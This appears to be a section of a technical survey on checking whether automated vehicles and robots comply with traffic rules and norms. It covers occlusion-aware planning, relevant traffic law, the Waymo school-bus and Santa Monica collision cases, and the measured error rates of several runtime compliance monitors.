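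IEEE 2846, a technical standard from 2022, makes such assumptions explicit but does not set their values. For common traffic situations, it lists the properties of other road users that a safety model must bound, such as their speed, acceleration and response time. The bounds should cover reasonably foreseeable behaviour. A company can therefore follow the standard and still assume that pedestrians never run, if it can defend that assumption as reasonable for the particular street.

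An assumed maximum speed for hidden pedestrians determines what the vehicle had to prepare for, whereas the earlier assumption that nobody leaves a crossing within 3 seconds only helped the monitor determine what had happened. If a child runs out faster than the assumed maximum, the observation contradicts the assumption, but the vehicle may still have met its duty.

Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, build a planner on assumptions of this kind. They describe three collisions between Waymo vehicles and road users hidden by larger vehicles: a car behind a city bus, a cyclist behind a delivery truck, and a turning car behind an SUV. The planner works roughly as follows:

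1. Record every position and speed that a hidden road user could have.
2. Move this set forward in time, using every action that such a road user could take.
3. Remove the states that the sensors would now have revealed.
4. Plan a route for the likely case, in which nobody appears, and keep a safe alternative ready for the case in which somebody does.

The first three steps resemble possible-run checking, except that they look ahead. Seeing an empty stretch of road is also informative, because a car that was not there a second ago cannot be very close now. The vehicle then only has to remain able to respond if somebody emerges, rather than drive as if somebody certainly will. Nyberg and colleagues guarantee that the vehicle avoids hidden road users who obey the rules, assuming that it correctly perceives everything in its line of sight. Their planner controls only speed, and they demonstrate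 it in simulation. The guarantee does not cover a vehicle that runs a red light behind the bus, or any pedestrian whose behaviour the model does not include.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, argue that avoiding every worst case may be impossible, because the vehicle might be unable to move until it has seen the whole hidden area. They instead require the probability of staying safe to be at least 1 − ε, where the designer chooses ε. They estimate this probability by simulating many drives from the vehicle's current position and speed and taking the share without a collision. In each drive, the vehicle continues normally while nobody is visible and brakes hard when a pedestrian appears. The controller accepts only actions that keep the expected probability from falling too quickly towards 1 − ε or, if it has dropped below that level, raise it.

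Wang and colleagues prove that if the probability starts above the limit, this method keeps it there, and they test the method in the CARLA driving simulator. The proof holds for their pedestrian model, so a street with more children than they modeled could be much more dangerous than calculated. The method expresses reasonable care as a number, but it leaves open who should choose ε, and a manufacturer, its passengers and pedestrians would probably choose different values.

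### What the law asks

Traffic law uses all of these standards, sometimes for the same manoeuvre.

| Text | Requirement | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, section 89 | Do not exceed the speed limit | Facts |
| Great Britain, Road Traffic Act 1988, section 3ZA | Drive as a competent and careful driver would | Care, plus what the driver knew |
| Germany, StVO, section 26 | At a zebra crossing, let pedestrians cross who recognisably want to | Facts that a driver could recognise |
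| California Vehicle Code, section 22350 | Drive at a speed that is reasonable given visibility, traffic and the road | Care |
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | Avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses ahead | Facts, limited to people in view |

A strict offence such as speeding requires no proof that the driver knew of it or was careless, and R3 translates it almost directly. The British rule that drivers must give way at a zebra crossing is nearly as strict. But in *Burns v Bidder* (1967), an English court held that a driver whose brakes had failed without warning had committed no offence, because he had lost control of the vehicle through an event he could not have prevented. A sensor failure is harder to classify because, although it is sudden like a brake failure, a manufacturer can expect sensors to fail occasionally and can design the vehicle to slow down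 when they do.

Under section 3ZA, on careless driving, the court considers both the circumstances a driver could be expected to be aware of and any the driver is shown to have known about. If the same test applied to a vehicle, the court would take into account a pedestrian whom the lidar detected in complete darkness, even though no human driver would have noticed her. Extra knowledge therefore raises the duty, but ignorance does not lower it below that of a careful driver, which limits the advantage of having poor sensors.

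In Germany, even an ordinary traffic fine requires intent or negligence, under section 24 of the Road Traffic Act. The same conduct can therefore be an offence in Britain regardless of what the driver knew, but in Germany only if the driver was at fault. German law also limits what drivers may assume about others. Under section 3 of the StVO, drivers must rule out any danger to children, older people and people who need help, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. Near a primary school, it would therefore be hard to defend the assumption that hidden road users obey the rules.

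These texts were written for human drivers. For driverless vehicles, legislators have had to decide who answers for a violation. California's Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect on 1 July 2026, lets a police officer issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a vehicle without a human driver appears to break a traffic law. The officer reports an alleged violation and does not have to establish what the vehicle detected. Such notices can inform the Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses the fleets, so the question of why the vehicle acted as it did comes up later, at the department.

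Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead judges a system by its expected rate of violations, so a single violation does not by itself mean that the system fails the test. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously "safely and legally", and it travels legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The Act's safety principles must aim both for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and for better road safety in Great Britain overall. An act is an infraction, in essence, if it would have been an offence with a person in control. For careless driving, somebody still has to decide whether that hypothetical person sees what is visible through the windscreen or what the lidar records. The government aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so the authorisation scheme has not yet been tested on a disputed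 case.

German law requires autonomous vehicles to be able to comply with the traffic rules addressed to drivers. If continuing the journey would break traffic law, the vehicle must put itself into a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping. This works well when the vehicle cannot determine whether it may cross a solid line, but less well when it cannot determine whether it is blocking an ambulance, because stopping could keep the ambulance blocked.

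Under section 7 of the StVG, the keeper of a vehicle is generally liable to compensate people the vehicle injures, without proof of fault, unless the cause was force majeure. An injured pedestrian may therefore receive compensation even if the vehicle took every reasonable precaution and a monitor found no violation.

### The Waymo school-bus case

US regulators have seen a long series of possible violations by Waymo's driverless taxis. The facts of these cases are fairly clear, but the reasons vary. American states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a folding stop sign) extended. The states write and enforce these rules, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates safety defects in vehicles.

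NHTSA opened investigation PE25-013 on 17 October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo vehicle approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street on 22 September and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. Nobody was in the vehicle to supervise it.

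According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed on 10 December, the company had designed its vehicles to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. When a vehicle had stopped or was stopping for a school bus, its software then sometimes determined that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the vehicle drove on. This explanation does not involve a failure to detect the bus.

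So two norms conflicted, and the software ranked them wrongly. The vehicle was already yielding to the bus when it decided to pass. Judged by the facts, it violated the rule, and on Waymo's account it could hardly claim ignorance, since its mistaken belief was about whether it was in the way. The vehicle also fails a test of reasonable care, because waiting a few seconds too long for a school bus does little harm. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes a system by Cai and colleagues that looks up the relevant law when it meets a school bus and concludes that the vehicle should stop. That lookup would not have been enough here, because the vehicle had begun to comply and then gave another aim priority.

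Waymo updated all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. The update stops the software from prioritizing clearing the way over remaining stopped.

### A wrong answer from a person

In the next documented failure, which had a different cause, a Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, met a school bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles. The Waymo vehicle was the first to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The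 assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the stop arms.

The standards now give different results. The vehicle violated the Texas law on the facts, but it complied on its own belief if that belief was whatever the human assistant told it. Under the reasonable-care standard, the result depends on whose evidence counts. The software stopped the vehicle, flagged its uncertainty and requested help, as one would want. But Waymo's system includes the assistant, and video from the scene shows the stop arms extended, so the system as a whole had access to the evidence and misread it. The findings do not explain why the assistant gave that answer.

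If a monitor on the vehicle had accepted the assistant's answer as fact, it would have reported "satisfied". The district's evidence came from cameras on the buses, which observed what the vehicle's own record could have missed. It would also be sensible for a vehicle to stay put until its sensors and the assistant agree, since the two were wrong in different ways and waiting had little downside.

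Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that he was confident the company had a better record around school buses than human drivers. This may be true, and it would be relevant under a standard of acceptably low risk, such as the British Act's, but it does not affect whether the vehicle broke the rule on 12 January.

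### Which standard the regulator applied

NHTSA counted incidents by what happened, regardless of what the vehicle detected. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the behaviour under investigation includes passing a school bus at any time while its stop arm is extended. Topka, who directs the agency's defects office, similarly cited a letter from the Austin school district reporting 19 incidents that violated state and city law, and asked whether Waymo would stop operating at the relevant times.

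The agency then asked for the information needed to apply the other standards. It requested an explanation of each decision, with views of what the perception and planning software was doing, a record of any remote assistance, and Waymo's method for recognising stopped school buses. These details could not turn a violation into compliance under the agency's definition, but they help to determine whether there was a defect, what caused it and how to fix it.

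Violations continued after the update. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) puts the number in Austin at 23 by late January, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes one on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency said that most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) explains that NHTSA closed PE25-013 in favour of the new query. NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed.

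"Most" is weak evidence about the remedy without the number of incidents and the period they cover. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update, and almost a year passed between the update and the query. If there had been 10 incidents before the update and 20 after, the monthly rate would have fallen by more than half, even allowing for a long summer holiday. The 12 January incident also shows that vehicles could pass a bus for a reason the recall did not address. Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026, but citations cover only violations that somebody recorded and pursued.

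Repeated incidents change what the company should have known. A first failure may be unforeseeable, but after a dozen citations the company has evidence that individual vehicles lack. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to suspend operations once there is proof that its vehicles break road rules. Under a care standard, the duty could fall on the company even if each vehicle drove sensibly given its own sensor data.

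### A child who ran out between cars

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, and she reported minor injuries. From the outset, NHTSA investigated whether the vehicle "exercised appropriate caution", given the school, the time of day and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

The preliminary facts in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) resemble the example of the parked vans. A girl got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The automated vehicle was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph (40 km/h) zone, having left a 15 mph zone about 12 metres earlier. The speed limit alone is therefore no reason to find the vehicle at fault.

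According to Blad, Waymo said that the vehicle detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo's model estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison concerns how quickly each driver reacts in the same situation, but the regulator's question also covers how fast the vehicle should have been going before anyone was in view.

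Assuming a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 8.0 metres. Stopping takes 8.6 metres from 17 mph, but only 7.1 metres from 15 mph. Waymo's actual reaction time and braking force may differ, but on these figures, a vehicle that had kept to 15 mph, the limit of the zone it had just left, would have stopped before reaching her. A rule that required it to avoid every child who might run out would have demanded a much lower speed, so the investigators have to decide how much caution the scene called for.

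In November 2026, Waymo announced another recall after a collision in which a vehicle had followed a police officer's directions and the officer was then temporarily hidden, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The vehicle had already identified whose directions to follow, so applying a care standard would mean deciding how long it could rely on the last signal it had detected, and whether it should have waited until the officer was visible again.

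## Tests on vehicles and robots

Cameras on school buses supplied the evidence of violations by Waymo's taxis in Austin. To find out how many of those violations a monitor inside the taxi would have reported, an engineer needs a record of events independent of the monitor's data. The engineer also has to withhold some data from the monitor, because sensors on the road miss things. The rover's monitor and ProbGuard ran only in simulation, and SENTIL's trial on a real vehicle's computer tested only how fast SENTIL ran. A few other monitors have checked recorded traffic or a moving vehicle.

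### German interstate rules on recorded traffic

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), wrote rules for German motorways as formulas and checked them on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. They suggest that traffic rules are vague because courts have to judge cases even when evidence is lacking. An automated vehicle records its surroundings, so they see no need for the same vagueness in its rules. They worked in four steps:

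1. Collect the parts of the German traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention and court decisions that concern a rule.
2. Write a precise version in ordinary language, which lawyers can check.
3. Define each fact it mentions, such as "in the same lane", in terms of positions and speeds.
4. Combine these facts into a formula of metric temporal logic.

The formula for the safe-distance rule adds detail to the legal text. A vehicle must keep a safe distance from the one ahead, unless that vehicle has cut in during the last few seconds. In that case, the driver behind has a fixed time to restore the gap. Because the formula includes this exception, the monitor needs no separate ranking of rules.

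The rules also account for vehicles that the sensors cannot detect. The safe-distance rule covers only vehicles within sensor range, so the speed rule requires a speed at which the vehicle can still avoid anything beyond its field of view. A recording of positions does not show what each driver could see, so an engineer has to assume a viewing distance to check this part of the speed rule on recorded traffic.

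Recordings also start and stop at arbitrary moments. If a recording begins one second after a car has cut in, it does not show the manoeuvre, and the monitor will count the short gap as a violation. A recording that stops too early can hide a violation. One rule forbids moving into the right-hand lane when a vehicle ahead on the access ramp is about to join the motorway. The formula expresses "about to join" as "eventually on the motorway", and Maierhofer and colleagues evaluate "eventually" only up to the end of the recording. If the recording stops before the other vehicle joins, the rule counts as satisfied even if the first vehicle moved into the right-hand lane. A monitor on the road could not report a violation until the other vehicle joined.

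### Thresholds taken from human driving

An engineer can make a vague rule precise by using ordinary driving instead of court decisions. Yu, Zhao and colleagues did this for Chinese traffic law in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (2024). They counted 93 provisions on how motor vehicles must drive and built a monitor for six of them.

The monitor splits each provision into a trigger and a judgement. For the ban on driving along a lane line, the trigger is that the vehicle overlaps the line, and the judgement is that it has done so for no more than 6 seconds. The monitor evaluates the judgement only while the trigger is true. It also arranges the provisions in layers. Overtaking includes changing lanes, and changing lanes includes a short time on the line, so the monitor checks the simplest trigger first and checks the others only if that one is true. One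 round of checks takes about 1.3 milliseconds.

Triggers save computation, but if the sensors miss the vehicle ahead, the monitor never checks the following distance.

Some provisions contain exact numbers, but others say only that a driver changing lanes may not "impede" others, or that a turning vehicle may not "interfere" with traffic going straight on. Yu and colleagues gave these words a meaning through two principles. There should be no crash, and the other driver should not have to react noticeably. They counted braking harder than 0.7 m/s² as a reaction, because a UN regulation uses this value to decide when brake lights may stay off. From recorded traffic they derived four thresholds:

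| Wording in the law | What the monitor measures | Threshold | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive "over or on" the lane line | Time overlapping the line | At most 6 s | 1,753 complete lane changes, 99% of them within 6 s |
| Not "impede" the vehicle ahead | Time to collision when the lane change starts | More than 1.8 s | 1,015 lane changes behind a slower vehicle |
| Not "impede" the vehicle behind in the new lane | Gap to that vehicle | More than 13.6 − 3.4Δv metres, between 0 and 50 | 767 lane changes |
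| Not "interfere" when turning left | Difference in arrival time where the paths cross | More than 3.4 s | 341 left turns ahead of oncoming traffic |

Δv is the speed of the vehicle changing lanes minus the speed of the one behind, in metres per second. The vehicle changing lanes needs a gap of 13.6 metres if the speeds are equal and 30.6 metres if it is 5 m/s slower.

Drivers differ so much that no threshold cleanly separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Yu and colleagues therefore tried different values for the last two thresholds and counted the errors. The value they chose for the gap wrongly flags 160 lane changes and misses 8 violations. In their data, 33 of the 767 lane changes had clearly disturbed the driver behind. If those 33 are the violations, the monitor catches 25 of them, and about 86 per cent of its reports are false alarms. This fits poorly with their view that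 a monitor for government enforcement should above all avoid false accusations. The threshold for left turns errs the other way, with 9 false alarms and 42 missed violations.

The balance depends on a weight in the formula that Yu and colleagues maximised. This weight sets how much a detected violation counts compared with a correctly cleared driver. They also claim that it is no coincidence that 3.4 seconds appears in both thresholds, and that people accept the same time difference everywhere. The two thresholds are weak evidence for that claim, because a different weight would have changed both.

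Yu and colleagues then ran the monitor on every vehicle in two sets of aerial recordings, one from congested Chinese highways and one from four city intersections.

| Rule | Vehicles or manoeuvres checked | Share in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the highway | 18,953 | 95.1% |
| Following distance | 18,261 | 84.5% |
| Driving on the lane line | 4,181 | 4.0% |
| Lane change | 3,729 | 19.3% |
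| Traffic lights | 12,994 | 9.9% |
| Giving way on a left turn | 5,467 | 1.9% |

The figure of 95 per cent comes from the law's minimum speed of 100 km/h in the left of two lanes, which the traffic was too dense to allow. Most drivers also could not keep the required 50 metres from the vehicle ahead. Yu and colleagues based their thresholds for the law's vague terms on what most drivers do, but applied its exact numbers literally, with no exception for congestion. The percentages are also a poor measure of the monitor's accuracy, because nobody judged the drives independently and the thresholds came from the same recordings.

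The field test used a self-driving commercial vehicle on a closed section of expressway in Shandong. The vehicle's driving system sent the monitor the vehicle's speed and position, data on surrounding objects, and the map. The researchers staged three violations, and the monitor reported all three. In one, the vehicle closed in on a slower vehicle, and the monitor reported a violation when the gap reached 50 metres. In another, it cut in front of a vehicle in the next lane. In the last, it drove along the lane line, and the monitor reported the violation 6 seconds after the vehicle first touched the line. Every scenario contained a violation, so the test could not measure false alarms in normal driving. The researchers also did not withhold any data from the monitor.

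### Twenty driving systems in a competition

Six provisions can be written by hand, but a whole traffic code takes much longer and changes over time. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this the main weakness of earlier monitors, including the one from 2024. They divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and described road scenes with 227 tags, such as "work zone" or "T-intersection". To automate most of the work, they use a language model to decide which tags belong to each provision. In each scene, the program retrieves every provision whose tags are all present and turns it into a list of things the vehicle must or must not do.

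As with a trigger, if the cameras do not recognise a work zone, the monitor does not check the work-zone rules. Errors in the tags have a similar effect. In tests against human labels, the model found 95 per cent of the correct tags, but only 76 per cent of the tags it assigned were correct. An unnecessary tag makes a provision apply too rarely, so if such errors reach the monitor, it will tend to miss violations.

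Jian and colleagues tested the monitor at a national competition in China, where 20 automated driving systems from research institutions drove through 15 scenarios. The vehicles and roads were real, but the other traffic was virtual. A computer in the boot received the paths of the vehicle and the virtual road users and compared them with the rules for that scene.

Of the 20 systems, 85 per cent made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings. They crossed double yellow lines, changed lanes over solid white lines or straddled a dashed line for too long. More than half failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians on marked crossings. The researchers had modelled the scenarios on places where human drivers often commit violations, and had timed the virtual traffic to provoke them. A single violation was enough for a system to count towards the 85 per cent.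 The figures therefore do not show how often such systems break rules on ordinary roads.

A computer generated the other road users, so the monitor had almost perfect information about them, and a parked van could not hide a virtual pedestrian from it. The vehicles' own cameras cannot film virtual pedestrians, so the driving systems must have received the traffic as data in some form. Most failures to give way were therefore probably planning errors. Jian and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that many systems treat other road users as objects to avoid and do not represent who has priority.

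Jian and colleagues report that experts verified all the monitoring results and found them accurate, but they give no rate of missed violations or false alarms. If the experts looked only at the violations the monitor reported, their check could reveal false alarms but not misses. Even a full review could not rule out an error rate just under 1 per cent if each system drove each scenario once, because that would make only 300 drives.

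### Which traffic light applies?

In a street with real lights and cameras, the monitor first has to work out which signal controls the vehicle's lane. Aniculaesei and Elhajji (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights*, measured how well their monitor does this in AirSim, a driving simulator. The monitor combines camera images with laser distance measurements. It deals in particular with the "dilemma zone", where a vehicle is too close to stop comfortably when the light turns amber but too far away to cross before it turns red. The monitor compares the distance to the light with two limits:

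- At the minimum distance for a safe stop, the vehicle must brake gently if the light is amber or red.
- If the light turns amber when the vehicle is close enough to cross in time, it must drive on.
- If the light turns amber when the vehicle is between the two limits, it must make an emergency stop.

Aniculaesei and Elhajji tested the monitor at 27 distances, with one run at each. It found the relevant light at every tested distance up to 76 metres and at none of the longer ones, and it measured distances to within 0.4 metres. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a vehicle needs 41 metres to stop from 70 km/h and 78 metres from 100 km/h. The monitor's range is therefore ample in towns but too short for a fast main road. The test had too few runs to rule out a miss rate of one in ten.

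At short range, the monitor also treated lights for other lanes as if they applied to the vehicle.

| Distance to the light | Irrelevant lights treated as relevant |
|---|---|
| 20 to 25 m | 1 to 2 |
| 10 to 20 m | 2 to 3 |
| Under 10 m | 3 to 4 |

Such errors matter most here because the stop line in Europe is usually 1 to 2.5 metres before the signal, so the monitor is most likely to mix up the lights just when the vehicle either stops or crosses on red. If the vehicle's own light is green and a neighbouring one is red, the monitor may report a violation that did not happen. It might do better to identify the right light from 50 metres away and track it, or to look it up on a map.

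In 100 further runs with target speeds of 30, 50 and 70 km/h, the vehicle never ran a light. The program both monitored the vehicle and applied the brakes, so these runs tested the two functions together. They don't show how many violations the monitor would detect in a vehicle it did not control. A person also gave the driving commands manually, in place of the automated driving system.

Aniculaesei and Elhajji planned to include rain and fog, but the simulator did not allow it, and they left sensor noise for later work. They assume that the monitor always detects the change from green to amber. As written, both formulas for that change require green at one step and amber at the next. If the camera loses the image between green and amber, neither formula applies, and the monitor will not require an emergency stop for the rest of the amber phase. Deleting single images in a test would show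 how often this happens.

### Robots and reference images

The norms for a robot arm may involve facts, such as "the gripper is holding the cup", that can be hard to define in terms of positions. The monitor of Kapoor and colleagues avoids such definitions by comparing camera images with reference images, but somebody has to decide how similar two images must be for the fact to count as true. The researchers chose the similarity threshold that worked best on a set of labelled runs and then tested it on other runs.

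They report an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect monitor. The score combines precision, the share of the monitor's reports that were correct, and recall, the share of true cases that it reported.

| Task | Who or what established the truth | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car reaches a goal | Exact position | 0.85 |
| Simulated car comes close to an obstacle | Exact position | 0.80 |
| Simulated arm stacks blocks | Simulator | 0.90 |
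| Simulated arm sorts blocks by colour | Simulator | 0.59 |
| Simulated arm picks up and places an object | Simulator | 0.96 |
| Real arms, five recorded episodes | Gripper signal | 0.81 on average |

The obstacle task is the closest to compliance checking. The monitor detected 94 per cent of the moments when the car was too close, but 31 per cent of its reports were false. The paper also reports that the monitor agreed with the truth 96.5 per cent of the time. A monitor that never reported anything would have agreed about 93 per cent of the time, since these figures imply that the car was too close only about 7 per cent of the time.

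Kapoor and colleagues also tried a more cautious threshold, based on conformal prediction, that should detect every true case in at least 90 per cent of new runs. For the goal task, recall rose from 0.83 to 0.93 and precision fell from 0.87 to 0.79. The threshold made little difference for the obstacle task.

The five real episodes come from a public collection of robot recordings. The monitor identified the order of the steps correctly in four of them and failed in one where different steps looked alike. Its lowest score was 0.53, in an episode with four steps. A language model that can interpret images averaged 0.39, but it was a small model from 2024, so the comparison is not very demanding. The correct answers used for scoring are also doubtful, because they were based on how far the gripper had closed, and a gripper that closed on empty air would count as holding the object.

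The camera delivered an image at every step in all of these tests. If something blocked its view, the image would probably not resemble any reference image, so the monitor could miss a breach of a norm such as "never hold the glass".

### Errors measured and errors not measured

| Study | Setting | Information available to the monitor | Measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maierhofer and colleagues | Recorded motorway traffic, over 2,500 vehicles | Recorded positions, speeds and lanes | No error rate for the monitor |
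| Yu and colleagues, recordings | Highways and intersections, filmed from above | All vehicles in the picture, map and signals | Lane changes: 160 false alarms, 8 misses. Left turns: 9 false alarms, 42 misses |
| Yu and colleagues, field test | One vehicle, three staged violations | Objects detected by the vehicle, and a map | None in three cases |
| Jian and colleagues | 20 driving systems, 15 scenarios | Exact paths of virtual traffic | None, according to experts |
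| Aniculaesei and Elhajji | Simulator | Simulated camera and laser data | Distance within 0.4 m, up to 4 wrong lights at short range |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Simulators and five real recordings | Complete camera images | F1 scores from 0.59 to 0.96 in simulation, 0.81 on average in real recordings |

The researchers did not remove part of the data in any of these tests to count how many violations the monitor then missed. Criado and Such made a similar measurement for robots in simulated offices, where detection rose with the share of corridors that had cameras. These tests include no such measurement for a vehicle whose sensors miss 10 or 30 per cent of the pedestrians around it.

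All of these monitors also return only yes-or-no verdicts, so the tests cannot show how often a monitor that can return "inconclusive" would do so in real traffic, or whether its yes-or-no verdicts would be more reliable. None of the researchers measured false alarms per hour of ordinary driving, or how often late or corrected data would overturn a verdict.

Existing recordings would be enough for a first test. Aerial footage shows every road user in the picture, so an engineer can calculate which of them a vehicle could have detected from its position on the road. The monitor would receive only those, and the engineer would compare its verdicts with those it gives on the full recording. To measure a miss rate of about 10 per cent to within two percentage points, the engineer would need about 860 violations. The highway recordings of Yu and colleagues contain 718 lane changes that broke the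 researchers' thresholds, and the engineer can reuse these lane changes at every level of sensor loss.

Which detections are missing matters as much as how many. Deleting detections at random is easier than working out what each vehicle could detect, but it would probably make the monitor look better than it is. A monitor can often fill a gap of a tenth of a second from the images before and after it, but not the longer gap left when a parked van blocks the view.
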